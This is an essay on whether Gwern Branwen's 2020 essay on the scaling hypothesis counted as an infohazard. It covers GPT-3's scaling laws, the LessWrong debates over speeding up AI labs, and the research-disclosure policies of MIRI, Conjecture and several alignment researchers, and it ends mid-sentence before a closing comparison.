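# Was the scaling hypothesis an infohazard? The debate over publicizing AI capability insights

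## What the 2020 essay claimed and why it could count as dangerous information

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks grow steadily more intelligent as model size, data and computing power increase, without fundamentally new algorithms. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen defended it in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a long essay on his website about GPT-3, the text-predicting model that OpenAI had announced that May. People read the essay on LessWrong, a web forum about careful reasoning and AI risk, and on its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. Many people there feared that AI more capable than humans could cause a catastrophe, and some worried that, if the essay was right, any laboratory it convinced would know what to build next.

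They worried about the spread of capability insights, knowledge that helps people build more powerful AI, including the mere knowledge that an approach works. Such knowledge might bring forward the date when AI matches or exceeds human abilities across most work, leaving less time to make the technology safe. The forums call this "shortening timelines." Whether Branwen's essay could do that depends on what it added to what OpenAI had already made public.

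### GPT-3 and the scaling laws

GPT-3 predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which is about 117 times as many as the 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged and trained eight versions of it, the smallest with 125 million parameters, to test the effect of size alone.

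The surprise was what the largest version could do without further training. Brown and colleagues gave the model a prompt containing worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, and had it continue the text. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with them, ahead of systems that other researchers had trained specifically for question answering. On LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, it beat the previous record by 18 percentage points. It did badly on some other tests, scoring little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

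OpenAI had reason to expect larger models to perform better. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had published a set of these laws in January 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Across models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, they found that each doubling of the parameter count cut the error by about 5%, and that it hardly mattered whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) traces the evidence for such laws back to Hestness and colleagues in 2017, and adds that it is still unclear why the error follows a power law.

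GPT-3 continued the trend through two more orders of magnitude of compute with at most a slight bend. Critics had argued from earlier LAMBADA scores that ever more hardware and data was "not the path forward", and Brown and colleagues replied in the GPT-3 paper that the path still looked promising. But they were more cautious than Branwen would be. They also warned that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits", and suggested adding images or learning goals from people. The curve and the news that it had continued were therefore public before Branwen wrote about them.

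### The argument from prediction to intelligence

Branwen doubted the scaling hypothesis for years before he defended it. He recalled in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024) that he had read the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil in the mid-2000s and considered it magical thinking to suppose that enough computing power would produce the right algorithms. He saw GPT-3 as the "crucial test", since a scale-up that large should have produced something unimpressive if scaling were bogus. The chart of few-shot results changed his mind for good. He then found people on Twitter dismissing the paper because the model did not set records, which he said "made me so angry I had to write all this up".

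The essay distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. In the strong version, researchers need only find one architecture that they can apply fairly uniformly and scale up. Sophisticated behaviour then emerges from training ever larger networks, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data at once. Branwen attributed the "weak" version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In this version, a general intelligence needs many separate algorithms, roughly one for each module of a mammal's brain, and researchers must invent each module before they can scale it up. He expected this programme to take another decade or two. His evidence that DeepMind held this view was indirect, mainly its choice of projects and its interest in neuroscience, and he was unsure whether Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, shared it.

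To explain why a machine that guesses the next word might learn to reason, Branwen followed a network through training, with rough figures for its error in bits per character. A network that guesses blindly has an error of 8 bits. Learning that "e" is more common than "z", and that a space comes every few letters, reduces this to about 5. Learning spelling and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together, such as "Washington" and "Jefferson", reduces it to a little under 3. At around 2 bits, the network's sentences start to make sense.

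From there, each gain is tiny and hard to achieve. A network that always picks the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle saves less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses at random between "he" and "she". Remembering ten sentences later that somebody is dead saves far less than that. Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character. He argued that the remaining gap consists of the cases that require causal reasoning, common sense or an understanding of other people's motives, because by this stage the network has already learned the easy regularities. Memorising does not close the gap. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so memorising works better at first, but the internet contains more sums than any network can store, and eventually the most efficient way to predict them all is to do arithmetic.

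This argument concerns a limit. It does not show how much text or computing power is needed to get near that limit, and Branwen admitted that for this reason the argument alone had never convinced him. Training might need more text than exists, models many orders of magnitude larger, or a different architecture. GPT-3 persuaded him that the required scale was within reach. A remark by Brown and colleagues counts against his argument. The training objective weights every token equally, regardless of its importance, so the rare errors that Branwen cared about most contribute almost nothing to the score that training improves. GPT-3 still had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge.

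### The loss calculation

To estimate how far scaling might go, Branwen used the curve from the GPT-3 paper:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

L is the cross-entropy loss, an average penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the actual next token. C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 2.57 × 3,640^−0.048, or 1.73. For a hypothetical successor with a thousand times the compute, it gives 1.24, a reduction of 28%.

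Branwen compared GPT-3's loss of 1.73 with a figure of about 3.3 for GPT-2 and concluded that the new model had halved the loss, but the two figures are in different units. His GPT-2 figure came from a graph in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, where he read off a perplexity of about 10. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a value of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Branwen converted perplexity back to loss with a base-2 logarithm, which gives 3.32 bits. But Kaplan and colleagues measure loss in nats, which use the natural logarithm, and the GPT-3 curve continues theirs. In nats, GPT-2's loss is about 2.30.

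| Model | Loss in nats | Loss in bits | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 10 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 5.7 |
| GPT-3 with 1,000 times the compute | 1.24 | 1.80 | 3.5 |

In either unit, the "halving" is a fall of about 25%. The formulas of Kaplan and colleagues give a similar fall, from 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.76 for a training run of 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The corrected comparison is still approximate because OpenAI tested the two models on different mixtures of text.

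Branwen asked what a further 30% reduction would bring if a 50% reduction had already brought so much. With the units corrected, the projected reduction is slightly larger than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so fixing the slip somewhat strengthens his question. The extrapolation is the weaker part of the argument. Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to break down at or before roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.7 nats, give or take a factor of ten, because the data in their recipe grew too slowly to support the predicted gains. GPT-3 was already close to that point, and the thousandfold step lies far beyond it, though Branwen did make his figure conditional on the curve holding. The formula also has no floor, although some of what people write is unpredictable even in principle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, adds a constant for that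 floor and treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, which may have a different slope in another regime.

A loss of 1.24 is also not enough to predict what a model could do. Branwen asked this question in the essay and answered that he did not know, and that as far as he could tell nobody else did either.

### Conviction as the missing ingredient

The essay's claims about money and belief matter most to the question of secrecy. Branwen estimated that GPT-3's training run cost around $5 million and that models with trillions of parameters would cost $10 million to $100 million, which are small sums for governments or large companies. GPT-3 had used only about twice as much compute as OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. He concluded that there was a hardware overhang, meaning that enough computing power for a large jump in capability already existed but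 nobody had yet used it that way.

Google Brain and DeepMind had the machines, budgets and staff to follow OpenAI, but Branwen thought they lacked "the courage of their convictions". He quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had said that the ideas behind deep learning were all there and that, once data and compute were available, people only needed the conviction that the combination would work. OpenAI, as Branwen saw it, was betting like a startup that "they know an important truth which is a secret", namely that the scaling hypothesis is true. By late October 2020, five months after GPT-3, he could find no new dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and predated GPT-3.

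He also quoted a passage about the atomic bomb by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener held that the only secret about the bomb the United States might have kept was that it could be built. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer approaches it differently and is "already some 50% of his way toward that answer". Because talent and laboratories are widespread, others will then find the answer within a few years without stealing blueprints.

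The comparison is imperfect, because no physicist could doubt the atomic bomb after Hiroshima, whereas many AI researchers read the GPT-3 paper and were unconvinced. Commentary could therefore do harm, since an argument may persuade people whom the result alone did not. But this skepticism is also why Branwen expected little to happen. He thought it "unlikely that many entities will modify their research philosophies", let alone start an "arms race". His forecast implied that the people best placed to misuse the essay were the least likely to believe it. An editor's note in the essay, dated October 2025, answers his question about such a race with "Roughly, yes".

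### Infohazards and exfohazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term information hazard, or infohazard, in a 2011 paper. GreaterWrong's *Information Hazards* reproduces a definition of the term: a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The harm may fall on anyone, including people who never learn the information.

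Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, objected to that broad sense in July 2022, in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*. He wanted to reserve the word for information a person would rather not hear for their own sake, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through. He contrasted this with a recipe for making nuclear weapons cheaply from household materials, which might well benefit whoever learned it, through use or sale, while society would prefer that nobody knew it. His realistic example was the DNA sequence of smallpox. "Infohazard" had also picked up mystical connotations, which he did not want people to attach to ordinary dangerous secrets. He considered "sociohazard" but settled on "exfohazard" for information that harms the world if it spreads. One commenter replied that people in biodefence already used Bostrom's broad sense, and that the rarer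 kind, which harms the knower, should get the new name.

Usage stayed mixed. The AI company Conjecture published an "Internal Infohazard Policy" two weeks after Yudkowsky's post, while "exfohazard" appeared in a LessWrong title that December. One advantage of the newer word for capability insights is that it makes clear that the dangerous reader benefits from reading. Unlike people who avoid spoilers, laboratories have no selfish reason to avoid news that scaling works.

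In Bostrom's typology, an idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk by spreading, even without the details needed to carry it out. The scaling hypothesis fits if it is true and faster progress is dangerous. A development hazard is an advance in knowledge that gives people new capabilities that cause harm, either directly or through competition between them, as an AI race would. But OpenAI had already released both the idea and the data behind it, so Branwen's own contribution falls mostly under attention hazard, which covers information that is already "known". *What are information hazards?*, a forum post on Bostrom's scheme, explains that an adversary faces a vast search for the most effective way to do harm, and that pointing to a few potent options shortens the search. The laboratories did not want to do harm, but they faced a similar search among research programmes, and Branwen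 told them which one to take seriously and why their objections to it were bad.

How much harm this could do depends on counterfactual acceleration, which is how much earlier something happened than it would have without a given publication. The essay could have caused acceleration only if somebody with millions of dollars to spend on computing missed the point in OpenAI's papers, learned it from Branwen, and acted on it before the next impressive model demonstrated it anyway.

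## The argument of 2020 to 2022 over whether discussion would speed up the labs

Branwen alarmed several readers, including Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London. Jones says "AI anxiety" first appears in his diary on 3 June 2020, with a link to Branwen's May newsletter. On 27 July, he posted *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) on LessWrong, working out what a much larger model would cost and which companies could pay for it. Readers soon asked whether he and Branwen should be spreading such ideas, and people on the forum were still arguing about it in late 2021.

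### The price of a larger GPT-3

Jones used the same $5 million estimate for GPT-3's compute as Branwen and guessed that staff had cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment, so he thought it "entirely plausible" that such a company would spend $1 billion or more on a model 100 times larger. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that would take longer to reach the market. He thought executives only had to stop seeing language models as "cutesy blue-sky research", and he expected GPT-3 to trigger the larger projects within months.

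Jones also thought the hardware looked overpriced. The $5 million estimate assumed Nvidia V100 processors at $10,000 each, performing 30 trillion operations per second. It takes 33 of them to reach one petaflop/s, and spreading their price over a year gives roughly $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. A consumer graphics card, the RTX 2080 Ti, cost $1,000 and could perform 125 trillion operations per second, which lowers the price to about $25. At that price, GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days would have cost $91,000, and a model with a thousand times the compute $91 million. Jones treated $25 as a lower bound that nobody would reach in practice, since otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

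Jones then considered what else might stop a company that had the money. A thousandfold scale-up would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, but the world's 130 million books contain more words than that. Chips were a tighter constraint. GPT-3 had taken the equivalent of about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so several companies scaling up a hundredfold at once could exhaust the supply. The most awkward obstacle was the limit of about 10,000 petaflop/s-days that Kaplan and colleagues had put on their scaling laws. At $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, a training run of that size would cost $10 million, a hundredth of what Jones thought a company might spend. He was guessing that scaling would still work beyond the limit. When a commenter pointed out that GPT-3 was already close to it, Jones said he might be misunderstanding something, but he suspected that the limit came from the short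 passages of 1,024 tokens in OpenAI's experiments.

### Should anyone have promoted it?

Branwen replied to the post, arguing that Google Brain and DeepMind lacked OpenAI's conviction. One reader offered to share the reply on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers and startup founders. Another was uneasy about giving it attention, because they considered OpenAI more altruistic than most AI groups and Branwen had written "essentially a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete with them".

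Jones thought the executives would come up with the idea without Branwen's help. Asking why a competitor has something you lack is "not a hard thought to have", and he would have been surprised if the leaders of both laboratories were not already fighting over it. He was more puzzled that OpenAI had released its API, the service through which outside developers could use GPT-3, because the release gave everybody compelling evidence of what the model could do. Someone replied that having a thought is a long way from acting on it. Carmakers could have decided at any time in the previous 15 years that electric cars were the future, and they had still been slow to switch. The comparison supports both sides, since companies that ignore obvious ideas will probably ignore an essay too, but an essay that persuades one of them may save it years.

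A LessWrong moderator then promoted Jones's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* to the site's curated list, which goes mostly to people concerned with safety. The moderator had worried about "infohazard-like risks" but decided, after talking to others, that the post added little to them. When Jones asked why, the moderator answered that plenty of people in machine learning already held the view, so slightly reducing their number would change little, whereas a good summary could create common knowledge and help people coordinate. The moderator added that Jones had stressed safety more than the next such post was likely to, and that the post had already found an audience on Hacker News, so leaving it off the list would mainly hinder the people most worried about the risk. The technology news site Slashdot also ran an extract, which brought the post to a general technical readership.

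The claim that the view was already common fits badly with Branwen's reply, which the same moderator praised. If the people in charge of Google Brain and DeepMind did not believe in scaling, it mattered little how many of their engineers did, because the engineers could not approve the budget. The point about Hacker News is sounder, but it defends only the decision to curate and could not have justified publishing the post. Each person who passes an idea on also gives the next person a slightly better excuse to do the same. The moderator raised coordination too, but did not say who would coordinate, or on what.

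Nine months later Jones called his post "shrill". No company had announced a training run with anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute, and he no longer expected one within 18 months of the post, though he still gave a tenfold increase a substantial chance. He had assumed that his reaction to GPT-3 was near the median, but it turned out to be an outlier, and he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to move into AI safety because of it. He wrote that the money was still there, but that persuading the people who controlled it was much harder than he had thought, and he was "not unhappy about this". His account undermines the moderator's belief that the view was common, but it also suggests that the post did little harm in its first nine months.

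### "A handful of years"

In August 2020, participants in another thread debated whether OpenAI's research was making an AI catastrophe more likely. One thought the research sped up progress but might make that progress smoother, because a lab that uses as much compute as it can afford now leaves less of an overhang, and so less room for a sudden jump later. Another objected that this would help only if OpenAI did not reach human-level AI during the speed-up.

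The first participant then argued that OpenAI could not change much by stopping. Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters "as practically an afterthought", and Microsoft seemed to have built Turing-NLG mainly to test DeepSpeed, its software for training large models. Neither company needed a theory of intelligence. Bigger models made better products, and the prospect of earning $100 million was enough to justify a $5 million training run, even without the prospect of $100 trillion. OpenAI's belief in scaling let it make one large leap, but others would get there "one paper at a time", "at best a handful of years" later.

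Branwen agreed that it would happen eventually, but he thought the gap mattered. He wrote that a handful of years is "decisive" for who gets there first. Many people's timelines had also become so short that a few years made up much of the time remaining. Shane Legg of DeepMind had long projected a date of around 2028, and on that forecast a two-year delay would have been a quarter of the time left.

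To explain why companies might leave an obvious idea alone, Branwen offered a rule for research that depends on scale:

resources × fanaticism < a constant

He thought the constant was very small. Many companies could have trained large image-recognition networks years before AlexNet, the 2012 network that won much of the field over to deep learning, but no researchers were fanatical enough to try until the price of the necessary compute had fallen to about $1,000.

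A reader objected that the inequality sign was the wrong way round. Money and conviction both help, so a project should need their product to exceed some large threshold. The objection is right about the rule as Branwen worded it, but his AlexNet example makes sense if the inequality describes the researchers instead of the project. Nobody has much of both money and conviction, so the product is small everywhere, and a project has to wait until cheaper hardware lowers its threshold to what somebody can supply. A persuasive essay could shorten the wait by raising conviction at an organisation that already has money. The rule cannot predict a date, because nobody can measure conviction, but it explains why persuading one person at Google might matter more than persuading a thousand on a forum.

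As evidence that the rich laboratories still lacked conviction, Branwen pointed out that 86 days after the GPT-3 paper, nobody had announced a new dense model even as large as Turing-NLG. He left out Google's GShard, which had 600 billion parameters but was not dense. The advocate of inevitability thought GShard still deserved some weight, as a "beast" that opened up room for further scaling. Even so, 86 days is too short a test, because a laboratory convinced by GPT-3 on the first day would still have needed to get a budget approved, write the software, train the model and decide whether to announce it. In 2022 Branwen himself wrote, under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, that Google Brain and DeepMind had both "moved enormously towards scaling" since May 2020. He thought DeepMind had done so fairly quickly, judging by when it had apparently started work on Gopher, its large language model.

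The two sides were partly worried about different harms. The advocate of inevitability granted that a pause at OpenAI would change who owned the technology, presumably for the worse, and thought it better for OpenAI to develop it in 2024 than for somebody else to in 2026. The advocate also doubted that two extra years would make much difference to alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Someone who accepts this has little reason to fear a publication that speeds up the whole field by a few months, and more reason to fear one that helps a careless laboratory overtake a careful one.

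### From timelines talk to OpenAI

The boldest claim about the forum's influence appeared in October 2021, in the comments on Jessica Taylor's memoir, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. Taylor worked as a researcher from 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. She wrote that people had discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive because a real conversation about it among rationalists, as people around LessWrong call themselves, "would cause AI to come sooner". Taylor did not think AI was coming soon, so her estimate alone would hardly have prompted a lab to speed up, and any danger lay in what others might say in reply. She also connected such warnings with her later breakdown, during which she believed she could destroy everything through subtle movements of her mind.

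A commenter asked whether anyone believed this and wanted to defend it. One person did, though they described the effect as "not a huge" one. They argued that discussion of short timelines had somewhat influenced research into scaling laws, that this research had somewhat influenced OpenAI's decision to scale its models aggressively, and that the decision had sped up progress by "a decent amount". They found this plausible because the community lived so close to some of the world's best AI labs, but they still thought public discussion had done more good than harm.

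The defender gave no names or dates for any of these steps. The step from timelines talk to scaling-law research is the hardest to believe, although a researcher who hears that AI may be close does have a reason to measure how fast it is improving. Taylor places the change of mood in early 2017, after AlphaGo, and recalls hearing that a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away. That suggests much of the influence ran from AI research to the forum. The same research could have turned laboratories towards scaling without LessWrong, and Hestness and colleagues published early evidence for scaling laws that same year.

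The case that the scaling laws encouraged OpenAI is stronger, since it published its own four months before it announced GPT-3. But Branwen counted OpenAI's first GPT model, its robot hand Dactyl, its video-game player OpenAI Five and GPT-2 as earlier examples of the same bet. OpenAI was therefore already betting on scale, though the laws may have helped it decide how much to bet. The easiest step to accept is that OpenAI then sped up the field, since even the person who argued that the advance was inevitable allowed that others might have taken a few years longer.

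The chain concerns conversations from years before Branwen's essay, many of them presumably in person. Even if every step holds, it does not implicate the essay, which came after GPT-3.

Another commenter thought the worry made sense in 2017 but not in 2021, because "the horse has left the barn". The defender replied that most AI companies were still not taking the scaling hypothesis seriously, so there was plenty of room for more of them to join in. The sceptical answer was that a company leader whom GPT-2, GPT-3, OpenAI and Branwen had all failed to persuade was unlikely to be persuaded by another LessWrong post. The defender agreed that one more post made little difference, but had realised over the years how many important people in AI read the forum.

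Jones is a small example of the overlap between the forum and the labs. The LessWrong page *All of Andy Jones's Comments + Replies* includes his answers to people asking about jobs at Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff. But someone who joins a lab already believes in its work, and the argument was about people who controlled budgets and were not yet convinced.

### A worked example

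To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose a post has a 1% chance of persuading the head of a rich laboratory to fund a very large model 24 months earlier than they otherwise would have. The expected acceleration is 0.01 × 24 = 0.24 months, or about a week.

| Invented case | Chance of changing the person's mind | Months until they would have changed it anyway | Expected acceleration |
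|---|---|---|---|
| A forum post before any impressive model | 1% | 24 | 0.24 months (7 days) |
| The same post after an impressive model | 1% | 6 | 0.06 months (2 days) |
| An impressive public product | 50% | 24 | 12 months |

People who say that scaling was inevitable are claiming that a convert would speed up a laboratory by only a few months. People who say that nobody important reads the forum are claiming that discussion there is unlikely to win a convert. The remark about the horse is a claim that the number of months fell between 2017 and 2021. Branwen's point about a handful of years doesn't change either estimate, but it makes each month of speedup more harmful. Speeding up one laboratory also doesn't necessarily speed up the whole field. If a rival is already ahead, the convert makes the race closer but doesn't necessarily make it end sooner.

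Even an expected acceleration of a week per post could matter, because a habit of open discussion produces many posts. If 50 of them appeared at once, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, and the expected acceleration would be about nine and a half months. Assuming independence probably overstates the total, because somebody who dismisses ten such posts will probably dismiss the eleventh. If the posts only persuade the same sort of person, the total stays close to a week.

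In real cases, people rarely know either number. In about 2014, one participant in the 2021 thread thought that software for manipulating images might also work on songs, since a song laid out by frequency is basically an image. The first similar paper this person knew of appeared in 2018. Posting the idea might have saved up to four years. It might also have made no difference, because the idea may have been bad or the companies with large music libraries may have had little reason to pursue it.

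Nobody in these threads tried to measure the benefits of discussion, which have to be weighed against the risk of speeding up the labs. The defender of the chain thought the balance favoured talking, but did not think it would be crazy for somebody else to conclude the opposite.

### Giving a date without giving the reasons

To several people in the 2021 thread, it seemed harmless, at least on LessWrong, to say that timelines are short, but possibly harmful to say which path to advanced AI made them short. One commenter would worry about the explanation if the path was obscure, or if it was well known but not widely accepted and the author had new evidence or good new arguments for it. The commenter gave the scaling hypothesis as an example of a well-known but doubted path. By that test, Branwen's 2020 essay might have warranted caution, but a later post that merely endorsed it would not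 have.

People had made much the same distinction in 2019, under an earlier post about the politics of AI timelines. A LessWrong administrator and MIRI employee who writes as Vaniver compared the subject to the atomic bomb, speaking only for himself. He argued that public discussion of whether a bomb was possible would have had downsides, and that secrecy was sensible. Likewise, if someone expects AI soon because two technologies might work well together, announcing this makes readers more likely to combine them.

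The reply was that forecasters could publish a probability distribution over dates, say roughly how much of it rested on private technical views, and share the rest of their reasoning, such as historical base rates. If forecasters stayed silent, safety researchers would be wrong more often and so do less relevant work, each of them would have to reconstruct the same arguments, coordination would be harder, and outsiders would take the field less seriously. Forecasts about AI are also usually wrong, and a wrong idea about how to build it reveals little. Vaniver mostly agreed, especially with this last point.

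But even a conclusion stated without reasons can reveal something. One commenter in the 2019 discussion gave the example of the Space Shuttle, which the United States justified with plainly unrealistic savings. Soviet planners assumed that the Americans were rational and must have a secret use for it, so they built a copy to be ready when the use came to light. There was no secret, but if there had been one, they might have found it by asking what the Americans knew. A respected forecaster who gives an early date without reasons may prompt others to search for the reasons in the same way.

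Withholding the reasons also prevents anyone else from checking them. A commenter imagined a researcher, Alice, who correctly believes that a topic is dangerous but cannot explain why without spreading the danger. If outsiders take her silence as bad faith, they punish her for being careful. The critic in the thread replied that Alice could argue from historical cases, or show the details to Carol, whom both sides trust, and let Carol report how dangerous they are. If Alice refused even that, the critic was willing to let her reputation suffer.

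## Rules for withholding capability insights, and the case against them

Some organisations adopted a standing rule for such cases. MIRI announced in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually in the expectation of a specific safety benefit.

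MIRI worked on what it called deconfusion, theoretical research meant to make the alignment problem precise enough to state. The staff could not tell in advance whether success would also help people build more powerful AI. A result might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks the upper and lower bounds of a calculation to show how large the rounding error could be. Interval arithmetic doesn't make computers faster, and MIRI would want everybody to have a result like that. A result could also resemble probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Since it can take years to find out where an idea leads, MIRI preferred to wait before sharing its results.

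The rule was also meant to help researchers think more freely. Those who expected to publish avoided whole areas of thought because they had not yet checked them for dangerous implications. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private, though the evidence for this is their own impressions. MIRI admitted that secrecy would make it harder to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems. It thought other people would lose little, and compared its research to Faraday's journals, which practical scientists could skip if they waited for Maxwell's equations.

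MIRI was worried about new theory, but the scaling hypothesis requires hardly any. MIRI noted that if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, MIRI's insights were less likely to influence how anyone built it. So someone Branwen convinced of the scaling hypothesis two years later had less reason to hide theory like MIRI's and more reason to worry about engineering results. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and they did not want a rule that was safe only if human-level AI was near.

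### Who should write the rules?

In September 2020, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked for guidelines that the whole alignment community could share. She thought it unreasonable to expect each researcher to work out alone which results to publish and what to do with the rest. She later suggested rating a result by how much it contributes to a missing ingredient of advanced AI, how close it is to a practical method, and how surprising it is. But she pointed out that a good list of missing ingredients might itself be dangerous to publish.

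A commenter proposed a simpler rule, that people should publish a result if its ratio of alignment to capabilities is higher than that of the rest of the world's research. The rule treats alignment and capabilities as quantities that each grow towards an unknown threshold. Suppose the world produces 1 unit of alignment and 20 units of capabilities a year. A paper that adds 1 unit of alignment and 10 of capabilities brings an alignment solution forward by a year and dangerous AI forward by six months, so publishing it gains six months. Kosoy objected that someone whose other papers had far better ratios than the world's average should still withhold one that barely beat it. The rule also depends on progress being additive, which is doubtful when one missing idea can block everything else.

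Another commenter warned that secrecy can attract attention. In 1979, the US Department of Energy sued to stop a magazine from printing Howard Morland's account of how a hydrogen bomb works. The lawsuit led people to think that Morland was at least partly right, and some of the supposed secrets had already appeared in a students' encyclopedia. The commenter favored publishing borderline results quietly, perhaps under a pseudonym. Somebody replied that software for comparing writing styles might one day identify the authors.

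The main dispute was over who should help write the rules. One critic thought alignment researchers should not write them without the wider machine-learning field, because the rules concerned that field's work and its researchers would become defensive if outsiders pressed rules on them. Kosoy answered that she wanted guidelines for her own research. "It is from them that I want to withhold things," she wrote of the wider field. She said its researchers did not share her assumptions about the risk, and she considered most of their work actively harmful.

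Kosoy was right about the rules she had in mind, since researchers can keep their own notes private without the field's permission. The critic's point matters more for results like GPT-3, because the people who held them worked at large laboratories and had no reason to follow a rule they had not helped write.

### Conjecture's policy

In July 2022, Conjecture, a London company working on alignment, published the full text of its internal rules. They covered only information that could directly speed up the arrival of AGI, AI with general abilities at or above the human level. Whenever a project began, its leader met the company's "infohazard coordinator", its chief executive Connor Leahy. They discussed what the project covered, what people had already written about it, who knew of it and who needed to know. Then they chose one of three levels:

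- **Secret:** only people on a written list may know.
- **Private:** only certain groups may know, such as Conjecture's staff or another alignment organisation.
- **Public:** anyone may know, and the company assumes that it can never take the information back.

Anyone could ask for a project to start as secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Each secret or private project had an access document listing who knew about it and what they could tell others. To bring someone new into a secret, a member first consulted the project leader and then told everyone on the list so that they could object, but Leahy made the final decision.

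Making a project less secret required more consent. Every member and Leahy had to agree before a secret project became private. Before a private project became public, every member had to agree, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, among others, as trusted outsiders. Anyone who leaked on purpose, including executives, would lose their job, but the company promised to be lenient about mistakes. If somebody asked directly, staff were supposed to admit that they were following a secrecy policy and explain why.

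When several people can each release an idea, the one who least fears the consequences decides for all of them. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Conjecture's rule guards against it by requiring unanimous consent, but this leaves the decision to the most cautious person, so the rule will tend to keep some harmless work secret.

Conjecture justified the access lists with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95^30, or 21%. The table gives Conjecture's other figures and adds the same calculation for a project with five people.

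| Chance that one person keeps every secret | All 5 people do | All 30 people do |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

The calculation assumes that people leak independently. Access lists also protect less than a reader might infer from the table. If the 30 people work on six separate projects of five, the chance that nobody leaks anything is still 21%, but one leak now exposes one project instead of all six, unless it comes from Leahy, who knew everything.

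The most unusual rule covered techniques that were already public. Staff could not reveal that Conjecture had used a published method to train networks faster, or even that it was interested in doing so, because the company thought such news draws more attention to harmful ideas. Researchers publish far more methods than anyone can try, so outsiders who learn which one a competent team has chosen can skip much of the search. Branwen's readers had the same worry about his essay.

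### Obscurity as protection

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed a much lighter approach in the same month. He argued that by default nobody cares what a researcher publishes. He put the median number of citations for a paper at about zero, excluding self-citations, and thought machine-learning practitioners were right to ignore theory until somebody showed that it worked. He concluded that a theorist without a wide reputation could safely publish most things, as long as they avoided "flashy demos". Wentworth would not publish a result that would directly and immediately improve AI, and he might not tell anyone about it. He thought researchers needed protection from spies only if their work might yield very large immediate gains and a spy agency was likely to notice it.

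By this test, GPT-3 was more dangerous than anything people wrote about it, because it was the demonstration. Wentworth also thought it was usually fine to repeat an idea that was already public, since its failure to catch on suggested it would not spread easily. But he made an exception for people with a very large following, so the danger of Branwen's essay would depend on how many people read him and how much power they had.

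Steven Byrnes, a fellow alignment researcher, replied that the readers to worry about are pioneers, who ignore fashionable results and search obscure papers for the one part they still need. He compared them to someone building the first rocket, who reads about heat-resistant tiles while everyone else is excited about faster trains. Wentworth accepted that this weakened his argument. Another commenter called the approach self-defeating, because alignment research is useful only if the people who build advanced AI find it.

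### The case for publishing nothing

Tamsin Leake took the strictest position in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024). Leake wanted alignment researchers to share ideas about AI only in private, with trusted colleagues, and to use LessWrong for teaching people to reason better. Since no private channel existed, Leake advised telling nobody for the time being. Leake accepted that this would make alignment harder but thought open publication was worse, because many more people, with far more money, were trying to build powerful AI than to align it.

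Leake also rejected the defence that an idea was "already out there", arguing that people should not spread a partly known idea even slightly further. On this view, Jones's post on the overhang did some harm even if most of the field already agreed with him, and the moderator who promoted it added a little more.

The four proposals would treat an essay like Branwen's differently:

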